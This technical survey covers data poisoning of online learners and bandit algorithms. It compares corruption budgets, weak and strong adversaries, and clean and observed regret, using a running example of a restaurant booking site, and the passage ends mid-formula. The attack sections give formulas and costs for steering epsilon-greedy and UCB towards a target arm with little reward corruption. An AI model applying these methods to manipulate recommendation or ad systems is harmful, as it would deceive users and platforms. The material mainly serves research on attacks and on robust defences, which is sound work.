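# Data poisoning of online learners through corrupted feedback: threat models, budgets and defences

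## What is an online learner, and how can its feedback be corrupted?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through the data it learns from. An online learner is an algorithm that keeps learning while it is in use. In each round, it makes a decision, receives feedback and updates before the next round. ("Online" here means one item at a time, not connected to the internet.) Someone who can alter part of the feedback can therefore influence later decisions. Researchers usually assume a limit on the total amount the attacker can alter, called the corruption budget C, and study how much harm the attacker can do within it and how a learner can limit that harm.

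The theory is most precise for the multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look alike but pay out at different rates. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), Thompson introduced the problem in the context of clinical trials and Robbins gave it its modern form.

Suppose a booking site has one prominent slot on its front page and K restaurants that could fill it. Each visitor is a round, and the number of visitors, T, is the horizon. The restaurants are the arms. In each round the site shows one restaurant, and the reward is 1 if the visitor books a table and 0 if not. An advertising platform works the same way, except that the arms are adverts and the reward depends on clicks. In the basic model described in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019),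 each arm's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution that the learner does not know. The average of that distribution is the arm's mean reward, which here is the chance that a visitor who sees the restaurant will book.

The site never finds out whether the visitor would have booked at one of the other restaurants, a limitation known as bandit feedback. Under full information, the learner sees after each round the reward every arm would have given, just as an investor who buys one share can still look up the day's prices of all the others.

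Suppose 80% of visitors book when they see restaurant A and 50% when they see restaurant B. B then has a gap, written Δ, of 0.3, and each showing of B loses the site 0.3 bookings on average. Regret is the sum, over all arms, of each arm's gap times the number of times the learner chose it, so a hundred showings of B produce a regret of 30. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than T, so its average loss per round goes to zero.

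### Where the false feedback comes from

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) is motivated by click fraud. A bot repeatedly makes searches that bring up an advert but never clicks on it. The advert's click rate appears to fall, so the platform shows a competitor's advert instead. Fake reviews by a rival can similarly steer a learner away from a restaurant. The corruption does not have to be malicious. Building works next door can make a good restaurant unpleasant for a few weeks, and the learner cannot tell the difference. In all these cases, most of the feedback follows a steady pattern and a small part does not.

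Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, place the attacker inside the system. Large platforms choose arms, collect rewards and update the algorithm in separate modules. An attacker can change a reward when the system matches it to the arm that earned it, or on its way to the module that does the updating. Besides lost revenue, they imagine an attacker steering readers of one political leaning towards particular articles, or funnelling most of the patients in a clinical trial towards one treatment. Their attacker acts after seeing which arm the learner chose, which is an important difference from the adversary of Lykouris and colleagues, who knows only the probabilities of the choice.

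Corruption also means that regret can be measured in two ways. Clean regret uses the rewards before anyone tampered with them, and observed regret uses the rewards afterwards. For the booking site, clean regret is surely what matters, since a fake review doesn't change how good a diner's meal was. Lykouris and colleagues work mainly with observed regret and note that switching between the two changes the learner's performance by at most C.

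### How a learner decides what to try

The learner has to try arms that may be bad to find out whether they are. The crudest method is epsilon-greedy, which picks an arm at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the arm with the highest average reward so far. If ε stays fixed, the random choices keep adding regret at the same rate and total regret grows in proportion to T, so ε is made to shrink over time. Slivkins shows that shrinking it like t^(−1/3), where t is the current round, gives regret of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Jun and colleagues study the faster schedule ε = cK/t, with c a constant, under which the number of random choices grows only like log T. On either schedule, the random choices ignore past rewards, so each is as likely to land on a bad arm as on a promising one.

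Better algorithms track how uncertain each average is. After n showings, a restaurant's average lies, with very high probability, within √(2 ln T / n) of its true mean, a distance called the confidence radius. Arm elimination shows the remaining restaurants in turn and permanently drops one when its average plus its radius falls below another restaurant's average minus that restaurant's radius.

UCB, short for upper confidence bound, drops nothing. In each round it picks the arm with the highest index:

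index = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

An arm can have a high index because its past rewards were high or because the learner has hardly tried it, and either is a reason to try it now. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) introduced this form of the rule, called UCB1.

Elimination and UCB both reach regret of order log T. For UCB the argument is short. Suppose that it shows B although A is better. Then B's index is at least as high as A's, and A's index is (almost certainly) at least A's true mean. But B's index is also at most B's true mean plus twice B's radius. So the gap is at most 2√(2 ln T / n), and rearranging gives

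n ≤ 8 ln T / Δ²

With a gap of 0.3 and 10,000 visitors, that allows about 820 showings of B and a regret of about 246. Increasing the horizon a hundredfold, to a million visitors, raises these limits by only half, to about 1,230 showings and a regret of about 368.

The learner's total loss grows with the logarithm of T, rather than staying constant, because wrongly giving up on A could lose it up to 0.3 × T. It must therefore keep the probability of that mistake to around 1/T, which takes on the order of ln T / Δ² observations. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that any algorithm that does reasonably well on every bandit problem must lose at least some constant times log T.

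The learner decides what to show a million visitors based on roughly a thousand observations of the arm it rejects. If false observations lead it to reject the better arm, it will collect little later evidence that could correct the mistake.

### Why early false feedback lasts

In this example, a simple learner shows A and B twice each, then always shows whichever has the higher average. An adversary erases A's bookings in rounds 1 and 3. The last two columns give the averages that a full-information learner would have over the same eight visitors, with the same two bookings erased.

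| Round | Shown | Recorded reward | Average of A | Average of B | A, full information | B, full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 (really 1) | 0.00 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | A | 0 (really 1) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | B | 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | B | 1 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 6 | B | 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
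| 7 | B | 0 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 8 | B | 1 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

With honest data, A's average after round 4 would have been 1.00 against 0.50, and the site would have kept showing A. Instead, A's average stays at zero. The learner never shows A again, so no true booking ever enters its average.

Under full information, the error shrinks as rounds accumulate. A total corruption of C lowers A's average after t rounds by at most C/t, which drops below the gap Δ once t exceeds C/Δ. Here C/Δ is 2/0.3, or about 6.7, and A takes the lead in round 7. Leaving chance aside, the learner loses about Δ in each of C/Δ rounds, for a total of about C. Under bandit feedback, the corruption is divided by the number of times A has been shown instead of by t, and that number has stopped growing, so the error stops shrinking.

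Real algorithms are harder to fool than this toy example, but a small amount of corruption can still defeat some of them. Lykouris and colleagues point out that corrupting the first rounds, on the order of log T of them, is enough to make arm elimination drop the best arm permanently. On the booking site, an adversary who erases every booking at A makes the algorithm eliminate A after about 32 ln T showings of each restaurant. With a million visitors, that means 443 showings each and about 354 erased bookings. The remaining 999,000 or so visitors all see B, and the clean regret is about 300,000.

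UCB recovers more easily, because the second term of its index keeps growing for an arm that it isn't showing. Once the adversary stops, UCB eventually shows A again, and uncorrupted bookings raise A's estimate. The adversary therefore has to keep corrupting feedback, but only rarely, because UCB shows A only about 110 times in a million rounds when every booking at A is erased. Epsilon-greedy also returns to an arm it has stopped favouring, but by chance. In the table's example, A needs about four uncorrupted showings to rise back above B, and with ε = 2/t these take until around round 440.

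### Learners that assume nothing about the rewards

Elimination and UCB assume that each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution. A second family of algorithms drops that assumption and allows an adversary to choose all the rewards. These algorithms have to randomise their choices, because an adversary who could predict the next arm could give it zero reward and the others high rewards in every round.

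Hedge is the standard algorithm of this kind for full information. It works with costs, which for the booking site are 1 for no booking and 0 for a booking. Each arm starts with weight 1, and after each round Hedge multiplies the arm's weight by (1 − η) raised to the power of its cost, where η is a small fixed number. It then draws an arm with probability proportional to its weight. With η = 0.1, two false costs of 1 reduce A's weight to 0.81, and if B's costs were 0 in those rounds, A's chance of being shown falls from 50% to 45%. Later rounds can reverse this drop. Slivkins proves that Hedge's expected regret stays below 2√2 × √(T ln K) for any costs between 0 and 1.

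*The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) adapts Hedge to bandit feedback with an algorithm called EXP3. The learner sees only the loss of the arm it shows, so it gives Hedge an estimated loss for every arm. For the arm shown, the estimate is the observed loss divided by the probability of choosing that arm. For all the others, it is zero. If the learner shows A with probability 0.05 and gets no booking, a loss of 1, it enters 1/0.05 = 20. It enters zero for A the other 95% of the time, so the estimate averages 1, the true loss. The extra weight on rare observations makes up for their rarity, and no arm's probability ever reaches zero.

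This protection comes with a weaker guarantee. If the adversary fixes all losses in advance, the regret bound for EXP3 is about 2√3 × √(KT ln K). For two restaurants and a million visitors that is around 4,080, compared with 368 for UCB on honest data. These are worst-case bounds, and actual regret may be much smaller, but EXP3's bound grows with the square root of the number of visitors, while UCB's grows only with the logarithm. EXP3's guarantee also concerns observed regret, so if the adversary falsifies enough bookings to make B the better arm on record, EXP3 can satisfy the guarantee by showing B. Lykouris and colleagues point out that EXP3 withstands a few early lies but cannot take advantage of most feedback being honest and steady.

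### How this differs from poisoning a fixed training set

Much of the earlier work on data poisoning deals with a fixed data set, where the attacker alters some examples before the victim trains on the whole set. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) explain how the problem changes when examples arrive in a stream. A model that minimises its error over a fixed set does not depend on the order of the examples. An online model is the previous model plus a small step, so one altered example affects every later version, and the attacker has to decide where in the stream to strike as well as what to change. The attacker may target only the final model or all the models along the way, as with a share-price predictor that is used every day while it learns.

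Wang and Chaudhuri assume that the attacker knows the entire stream in advance. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, consider a more realistic attacker who sees each item only as it arrives and knows neither the future items nor the distribution behind them. This attacker can observe how each alteration affects the model and adapt the next one, which they think could make online poisoning the more severe threat. The attacker's ignorance of the future may not protect the victim much, since *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) reports that well-calibrated greedy attacks can do as much damage as attacks that use full knowledge of the incoming data.

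In all three of these papers, the next example doesn't depend on what the model has learned so far. A bandit learner, by contrast, gathers data through its own choices, so a false reward in round 3 can determine which true rewards it collects in round 3,000.

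## What can the adversary see, change and spend?

Two learners' guarantees against an adversary with a budget of 100 may differ in whether they cover an adversary who sees each choice before acting, and in how they count the budget. The order in which the learner and adversary move makes the largest difference.

### Who moves first

In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, the adversary has to commit before the learner draws its arm. Each round runs as follows:

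1. The learner sets the probability with which it will choose each arm.
2. The environment draws a reward for every arm.
3. The adversary sees these rewards, the learner's probabilities and everything that happened in earlier rounds, and replaces the rewards with corrupted ones.
4. The learner draws an arm and receives that arm's corrupted reward.

This is a weak adversary, although it knows a great deal. It lacks only the result of the learner's draw in the current round.

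A strong adversary moves last. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, set out this order:

1. The learner chooses an arm.
2. The environment draws a reward for that arm.
3. The adversary sees the arm and its reward, and chooses a corrupted reward.
4. The learner receives the corrupted reward and never sees the original.

The attacker that Jun and colleagues place inside a platform acts after seeing the learner's choice. So does the attacker in *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions* (Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues, 2020), who detects which network route a sender has chosen and floods it with dummy packets. A rival who decides tonight how many bad reviews to post tomorrow is closer to the weak adversary. Click fraud is harder to classify. Lykouris and colleagues model it with a weak adversary, but a bot sees which advert appears before it decides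 whether to click, at least on its own visits.

Papers use different names for these two adversaries. Kang, Hsieh and Lee (2023), in *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions*, use "weak" and "strong" as this report does. Wang and colleagues call the weak adversary "medium" and keep "weak" for one that ignores the learner's behaviour. They also use "corruption" for the weak model and "attack" for the strong one, but Yang and colleagues study a strong adversary in a paper with "corruptions" in its title. Yang and colleagues call the strong adversary "targeted" and the weak one "oblivious". Ito (2021) also uses "oblivious" for the weak adversary, in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*. "Oblivious" is an unfortunate choice because bandit theorists normally use it for an adversary who fixes everything before the first round, whereas a weak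 adversary can react to every past round.

### Why a hidden choice protects the learner

A weak adversary can target an arm, but it does not know in which rounds a randomising learner will choose that arm. Suppose the booking site shows restaurant A with probability 5% in each of 1,000 rounds, so that about 50 visitors see it, and the adversary can erase ten bookings. A strong adversary waits for visitors who see A and book, then erases ten of those bookings, which lowers A's average by 10/50, or 0.2. A weak adversary has to pick its ten rounds without knowing whether A will be shown. Each round has a 5% chance of showing A, so on average only 0.5 of the ten erasures affects A's record, and A's average falls by 0.5/50, or 0.01.

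Suppose a learner chooses an arm with probability q in each of N rounds, so that it observes the arm about qN times. A strong adversary with budget C can shift the average of these observations by C/(qN). Only about qC of a weak adversary's budget affects these observations, so the shift is qC/(qN) = C/N, the same dilution that a full-information learner gets. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) proves that, with high probability, the weak adversary's shift stays below 2C/N plus a term no larger than ordinary sampling error.

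EXP3 shows the same effect, because it gives extra weight to observations of rarely chosen arms. When A has probability 0.05, a weak adversary's false loss is multiplied by 20, but only in the one round in twenty, on average, when the learner draws A. A strong adversary can wait until the learner draws A, so every unit of corruption it uses is multiplied by 20. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, identify this as the main obstacle to using such weighted estimates against a strong adversary.

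The protection is greatest for arms that the learner rarely shows, such as one that an adversary has already made look bad. Suppose the site still shows A to 1% of a million visitors, at random. A strong adversary can erase every booking at A with about 8,000 units, because only 10,000 visitors see A and 80% of them book. A weak adversary would have to cancel A's reward in every round in which the visitor would have booked there, which takes about 800,000 units.

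A deterministic learner has no such protection against a weak adversary. UCB computes its next arm from past data, so an adversary who knows the data and the rule can compute it too, as Lykouris and colleagues point out. A weak adversary can therefore predict the roughly 110 rounds in a million in which UCB still tries the suppressed arm A and, like a strong adversary, needs at most about 110 units.

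### How to count the budget

In the following example, visitors leave a rating between 0 and 1 instead of booking or not booking. The adversary is weak, so it decides how to change both restaurants' ratings before the site chooses between them.

| Round | Shown | True rating of A | True rating of B | Change to A | Change to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.8 | +0.6 |
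| 3 | B | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | B | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 6 | B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | A | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 9 | B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Let cₜ(a) be the adversary's change to the feedback for arm a in round t, and aₜ the arm the learner shows. Papers on weak adversaries usually add up the largest change in each round, Σ maxₐ |cₜ(a)|. Papers on strong adversaries add up the changes to the shown arm only, Σ |cₜ(aₜ)|. Others count the corrupted rounds or limit the size of each change.

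| Measure | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any arm, summed | 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Change to the shown arm, summed | 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Rounds with a change to any arm | 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 | 5 |
| Rounds with a change to the shown arm | 1, 2, 8 | 3 |
| Fraction of rounds with a change to any arm | 5/10 | 50% |
| Smallest cap that allows these changes | round 1 | 1.0 |

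The two sums differ because the changes to A in rounds 3 and 5 never reach the learner, and in round 2 only the smaller of the two changes does. The gap can be much wider. If the site shows A to one visitor in a hundred and the adversary alters A's rating by the same amount in every round, the first sum is about a hundred times the second.

Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, show that choosing between these sums is equivalent to choosing between a weak and a strong adversary. (In a linear bandit, each arm has a list of d features, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them.) A strong adversary follows a rule such as "if the learner shows A, subtract 1; if it shows B, do nothing". It could commit to that rule before the learner's draw, as a weak adversary must, provided that only the change to the arm shown counted towards its budget. A weak adversary's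 budget counts the largest change it has planned, whether or not the learner sees it.

Wang and colleagues warn against concluding that the two models are nearly the same just because their definitions of C look alike. This is compatible with the equivalence, since the same value of C allows far more corruption of the record when unseen changes don't count toward it. The two sums are equal for a deterministic learner, because the adversary knows which arm the learner will choose and leaves the others alone.

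Counting corrupted rounds, as Gupta and colleagues do in part of their paper, suits fake reviews, where each false record takes about the same effort. But the size of each change must also be capped. Without a cap, corrupting a single round with a rating of −100 would lower an average over 1,000 visitors by 0.1. If ratings must lie between 0 and 1, the same drop takes at least 100 false ratings. That range automatically caps each change at 1. Di and Gu also assume a cap of 1 and note that this loses little generality, since a learner that knows the possible range can cut off any value outside it.

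A limit on the fraction of corrupted rounds lets the total grow in proportion to T. At 1%, a million visitors include 10,000 false records, far more than most results with a fixed budget can tolerate. Restricting when corruption can occur usually makes this manageable. In one model that Gupta and colleagues discuss, each round is corrupt independently with probability η. To the learner, this is like shifting every mean by up to η. With η = 0.1, A's apparent mean could fall from 0.8 to 0.7 and B's could rise from 0.5 to 0.6, and A would still be ahead. Another model, which they attribute to Kapoor, Patel and Kar, applies the limit to every opening stretch of rounds, so a 10% limit rules out any corruption in the first nine rounds. The ten-round example would violate even a 90% limit of this kind, because its first round is corrupt.

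Liu and colleagues list three further measures from earlier work on linear bandits. The simplest multiplies the largest change in any round by T, which gives 10 for the example. It suits a model that is slightly wrong in every round but overstates the damage when large errors are rare. The other two multiply the sum of the squared changes by T and take the square root, which gives √(10 × 1.52), about 3.9, for the shown arms and √(10 × 2.8), about 5.3, for the largest changes. Both equal the plain sums if the adversary spreads its changes evenly over all rounds and exceed them otherwise.

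### Clean and observed regret

Over the ten rounds, A's true ratings add up to 8.0 and B's to 5.0, while the restaurants the site showed earned 5.9, so the clean regret is 8.0 − 5.9 = 2.1. In the corrupted ratings, A's total is 4.4, B's is 5.6 and the learner's is 5.1, so the observed regret is only 5.6 − 5.1 = 0.5. The observed regret is lower because the corruption made B look like the better restaurant and the learner showed B in seven of the ten rounds.

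If C is the sum of the largest change in each round, corruption can change the learner's total and the best arm's total by at most C each. Clean and observed regret therefore differ by at most 2C, as Ito notes. Here 2C is 7.2 and the actual difference is 1.6. The difference is small when C is small, but when C is large, observed regret can miss most of the harm. Gupta and colleagues give an extreme case in which two arms have rewards of exactly 0 and 1, and the adversary tosses a coin each round to decide whether to swap them. The feedback doesn't distinguish the arms, so a learner will often do no better than guessing. EXP3's observed regret still stays near √T, because its losses in the unswapped rounds cancel against its gains in the swapped ones.

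Which regret to use depends on whether the corruption changes actual outcomes or only the feedback the learner receives. Clean regret suits click fraud and fake reviews, and Gupta and colleagues also propose a variant for such cases that counts only the uncorrupted rounds. Ito gives the example of a learner that follows corrupted expert forecasts. Observed regret suits this case because the learner's actual performance depends on the corrupted forecasts. Observed regret also suits the building works next to a restaurant, because the diners really do have a worse evening.

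Yang and colleagues mainly use a mixed measure that compares the best arm's original rewards with the learner's corrupted ones. In the example, this gives 8.0 − 5.1 = 2.9. The measure suits their flooded network, where the delay on the chosen route is real but would not have occurred on a route the attacker left alone.

The choice between observed and clean regret also affects how a guarantee looks. For learners with full information, Ito proves a bound on observed regret in which corruption adds a term of order √(C log K/Δ). When converted to clean regret, the bound grows linearly in C, so comparing the square-root term with another paper's linear term would be misleading.

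### What the adversary alters

In most of this theory, the adversary can change only rewards. But an adversary could also alter the action, so that the site chooses A but the visitor sees B, and the learner credits A with B's result. Or it could alter the context, which is what the learner knows about a visitor before choosing, such as their location. The learner then attributes a genuine booking to the wrong kind of visitor.

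Sometimes these other attacks can be treated as changes in reward. Kang and colleagues study bandits with a continuous range of arms, such as prices, where the mean rewards of two arms a distance x apart differ by at most x. If an attacker moves the chosen arm by 0.1, the mean reward changes by at most 0.1, so a defence against reward changes of that size also covers this attack. This limit doesn't hold for unrelated arms, such as two restaurants, where swapping one for the other can change the mean reward by the full difference between their means.

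Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, consider the usual strong adversary unrealistic for recommendation sites. An attacker cannot overwrite the ratings of thousands of real customers, but can open fake accounts and review a restaurant that the site did not show them. Their attacker therefore leaves genuine feedback alone and adds false records. They measure the attack by the number of false records and by the sum of the distances between the false rewards and the arm's true mean. If A has a true mean of 0.8, ten false ratings of zero add ten records and a total deviation of 8.

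The timing of the changes can also differ. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, consider a news site that collects clicks all day and updates its learner at night. An attacker with access to the stored data can wait until the end of the day and choose all its changes together. They measure an attack's size by the square root of the sum of squared changes, so many small changes count for less than a few large ones with the same total.

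### What each side knows and wants

Authors usually assume a less informed adversary when they study attacks than when they study defences. An attack is more worrying if it needs little knowledge, whereas a defence is more reassuring if it holds against an adversary who knows everything. Kang and colleagues want to protect the learner, so even their weak adversary knows every arm's true mean and every reward in the current round. The attacker in Jun and colleagues' paper knows neither, because they want to show that an attack is practical.

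If the attacker knew the means, the attack would be easy. To promote B, it would subtract slightly more than 0.3 from A's reward whenever the site showed A. B would then be the best arm in the data, and any no-regret learner would settle on it. An attacker that doesn't know the means has to estimate the gap from the rewards it sees. Jun and colleagues design separate attacks of this kind for epsilon-greedy and UCB, so their attacker has to know which algorithm it faces. Liu and Shroff's online attack works even if the attacker knows neither the means nor the algorithm. Jun and colleagues also found that an attacker that knows the number of rounds in advance can attack UCB with less total change to the rewards.

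Whether the learner knows C also matters. Di and Gu assume that it does, as do Liu and colleagues in their main results. Kang and colleagues doubt that a learner would ever have a good upper bound on C in practice. A budget-agnostic algorithm does not need such a bound.

The adversary's goal also varies. Jun and colleagues count an attack as successful if the learner chooses the target arm in T − o(T) rounds, which means that the share of exceptions must shrink to zero as T grows. Exceptions that grow like √T, such as a thousand in a million rounds, would meet this criterion, but a fixed 1% of rounds would be too many. Liu and Shroff require only that the number of times the learner chooses the target be proportional to T. In Wang and colleagues' model, the adversary has no target arm and tries to maximise the learner's regret.

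An attack that successfully promotes an inferior target always produces regret in proportion to T, but the amount depends on the target's gap. If B appears in 990,000 of a million rounds, the clean regret is at least 297,000. If the target is instead a restaurant with a mean of 0.79, the site may lose only 9,900 bookings, although the favoured restaurant gains just as much exposure. An adversary who only wants to cause losses just has to keep A off the page, and it doesn't matter which bad restaurant the site shows instead.

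The table compares the main papers. "Largest change" and "shown arm" refer to the two sums above. For defences, the knowledge column shows what the learner knows about C.

| Paper | Adversary | What it alters | Budget or cost | Knowledge | Success or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | Weak | Rewards of all arms | Largest change | Learner not told C | Observed regret |
| Gupta and colleagues | Weak | Rewards of all arms | Largest change | Learner not told C | Clean regret |
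| Ito | Weak | Losses of all arms | Largest change, in expected loss | Learner not told C | Observed regret |
| Kang and colleagues | Both | Rewards | Largest change; shown arm if strong | Learner told C or not | Clean regret |
| Liu and colleagues | Both | Rewards | Both sums | Learner told C in the main results | Clean regret |
| Wang and colleagues | Strong | Reward of the shown arm | Shown arm | Learner told C or not | Clean regret |
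| Di and Gu | Strong | Reward of the shown arm | Shown arm, at most 1 per round | Learner told C | Clean regret |
| Yang and colleagues | Strong | Reward of the shown arm | Shown arm | Learner told C for the main guarantee | Best arm's original rewards minus learner's corrupted ones |
| Jun and colleagues | Strong | Reward of the shown arm | Shown arm | Attacker knows the algorithm but not the means | Target in T − o(T) rounds |
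| Liu and Shroff, online attack | Strong | Reward of the shown arm | Shown arm | Attacker knows neither algorithm nor means | Target in a number of rounds proportional to T |
| Zeng and colleagues | Adds records between genuine rounds | The learner's history | Number of records and total deviation | Attacker knows the algorithm but not the means | Target in T − o(T) genuine rounds |

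## How cheaply can corrupted rewards make a learner choose a target action?

A strong adversary who wants a booking site to show restaurant B instead of A can make A's ratings look worse or B's look better. Making A look worse takes far less corruption. If the learner's regret grows like log T over T rounds, the total corruption needed for this attack also grows only like log T, and against UCB an attacker can succeed with even less.

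### The oracle attack

Jun and colleagues start with what they call the oracle attack, in which the attacker knows every arm's mean reward. When the learner chooses an arm other than the target, the attacker lowers the reward by that arm's mean minus the target's, plus a small margin m. The attacker doesn't change rewards from the target or from any arm whose mean is already at least m below the target's.

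The learner now faces an ordinary bandit problem in which the target is the best arm and every other arm has a gap of at least m. Suppose its regret on this problem is at most c log T, where c is a constant that depends on the problem. Each choice of another arm adds at least m to the regret, so

m × (choices of other arms) ≤ c log T

The other arms therefore get at most (c/m) log T rounds between them. The target gets all the rest, which is T − o(T). The attacker pays only in the rounds that go to other arms. If L is the largest lead any arm has over the target, each of those rounds costs at most L + m, so the total cost is at most

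(L + m) × (c/m) × log T

The faster a learner abandons inferior arms, the fewer rounds the attacker has to pay for.

Suppose a site uses UCB to choose between A, whose ratings average 0.8, and B, the attacker's target, whose ratings average 0.5. Subtracting 0.4 from each of A's ratings puts A 0.1 below B. With T visitors and a gap of Δ, UCB's limit on showings of A is 8 ln T/Δ², or about 11,050 for a million visitors, so the attacker changes ratings by at most about 4,420 in total. Adding 0.4 to each of B's ratings would create the same gap and limit, but the attacker would have to do so in the 989,000 or so rounds in which the site shows B, for a total change of about 396,000. The attacker could not stop once B was ahead, because B's true ratings would pull its average back towards 0.5. Jun and colleagues simulated both strategies for 10,000 rounds, and the total change grew logarithmically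 when they lowered the other arm's rewards and linearly when they raised the target's.

Larger changes to each reward can reduce the total corruption an attack needs. If the attacker subtracts 0.6 instead of 0.4, the gap grows to 0.3, UCB shows A at most about 1,230 times, and the total corruption falls from 4,420 to about 740. Jun and colleagues calculate that the best margin against UCB grows like √(log T), and that the total corruption then grows at the same rate.

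The case against raising the target's rewards assumes that the attacker corrupts rewards round by round. Liu and Shroff also study an attacker who rewrites a whole day's data at night, for whom raising them can make sense. Suppose the site has 900 ratings of A averaging 0.8 and 100 ratings of B averaging 0.5. To put B ahead with the smallest sum of squared changes, the attacker lowers each of A's ratings by 0.03 and raises each of B's by slightly more than 0.27. B's average is easier to move because it rests on fewer ratings. Liu and Shroff show that the best attack of this kind on epsilon-greedy or UCB can be found by solving a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem. In 1,000 simulated trials with five arms and 1,000 rounds of data, every attack succeeded. The total change stayed below 10% of the size of the original rewards for epsilon-greedy and below 2% for UCB, with both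 sizes measured the same way. However, each attack controls the learner only until its next update, and by then B has a full day of genuine ratings.

### Attacking without knowing the means

An attacker who doesn't know the arms' mean rewards could subtract the same fixed amount from the rewards of every arm except the target. Jun and colleagues prove that this works only if the amount exceeds the largest gap between another arm's mean reward and the target's. If the attacker guesses too low, another arm stays ahead and the attack fails, but guessing too high may mean changing the rewards more than necessary. In their own attacks, the attacker instead estimates the means from the observed rewards.

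They assume that rewards vary around their means no more widely than a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, which both sides know. The attacker uses this to compute an error margin for an average of n rewards:

β(n) = σ √( (2/n) × ln(πKn²π/(3δ)) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's average of uncorrupted rewards stays within β(n) of its true mean at all times.

Against epsilon-greedy, the attacker acts only when the learner chooses an arm other than the target. With A as the other arm and B as the target, it makes the smallest change that ensures

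recorded average of A ≤ average of B − 2β(number of B's rewards)

The margin of 2β allows for bad luck. B's average might currently be too high by β and later turn out too low by β, and it would still not fall below A's. Until the next showing of A, the attacker can therefore do nothing. To find the change, it works out the largest total that A's record may have and removes the excess:

change = max{0, S + r − n × (average of B − 2β)}

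Here S is the sum of A's earlier recorded rewards, r is the new true reward, and n is the number of times the learner has chosen A, including this time.

Suppose σ is 0.1, δ is 0.05, A's mean is 1, and B's average is 0. When the learner chose A for the third time, B had 50 rewards, so the attacker pushed A's average down to −0.143 and its total to −0.43. By the time the learner chooses A a fourth time, B has 1,000 rewards, and A's average only has to be at or below −0.039. The true reward is 1.05, which would bring A's total to 0.62. The total may be at most 4 × (−0.039), or about −0.155, so the attacker subtracts about 0.78 and the learner records 0.27. The change is smaller than the gap of 1 between A and B because the earlier changes pushed A's average lower than it now needs to be.

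Under this attack, epsilon-greedy chooses the target whenever it isn't exploring at random. With the exploration schedule cK/t, it explores each other arm about c ln T times over T rounds, and each time the attacker has to change the reward by roughly that arm's lead over the target. Jun and colleagues bound the total change by a term of order log T times the sum of the leads, plus a term of order σK√(log T), ignoring log log factors. In a simulation where the lead and σ were both 0.1, epsilon-greedy chose the target in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack.

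UCB needs a larger margin, because its index adds a bonus for uncertainty to A's average. In the version they attack, the bonus is 3σ√(ln t/n). The attacker therefore keeps A's average below B's by a further amount Δ₀, which it chooses. UCB can return to A only while A's bonus is larger than Δ₀, which limits how often it chooses A:

N = 2 + (9σ²/Δ₀²) × ln T

For two arms with gap Δ, the attack cost is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

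N(Δ + Δ₀) + σ √( 32N × ln(2π²N²/(3δ)) )

With σ = Δ₀ = 0.1, a gap of 1, a million rounds and δ = 0.05, N is 2 + 9 × 13.8, or about 126. The first term of the total corruption is 126.3 × 1.1 = 139.0 and the second is 24.3, for a sum of about 163. That much corruption makes UCB choose the inferior arm in all but about 126 of the million rounds.

The margin of 0.1 is a poor choice here, as the same formulas show for larger ones:

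| Margin Δ₀ | Most choices of A | Bound on attack cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 126 | 163 |
| 0.37 | 11 | 21 |
| 1.1 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 11 |

The best margin is of order σ√(log T), so the attacker has to know T to set it. Jun and colleagues' bound grows like √(log T) with this margin and like log T with a fixed margin of order σ. In one of their ten-million-round simulations, UCB chose the target in all but two rounds under attack, compared with only 156 rounds without the attack.

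### A few very large changes

Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, achieves the lower cost without knowing the horizon. The attack replaces the fixed margin with one that grows exponentially in n, the number of times the learner has chosen A:

recorded average of A ≤ average of B − 2β(number of B's rewards) − 3σeⁿ

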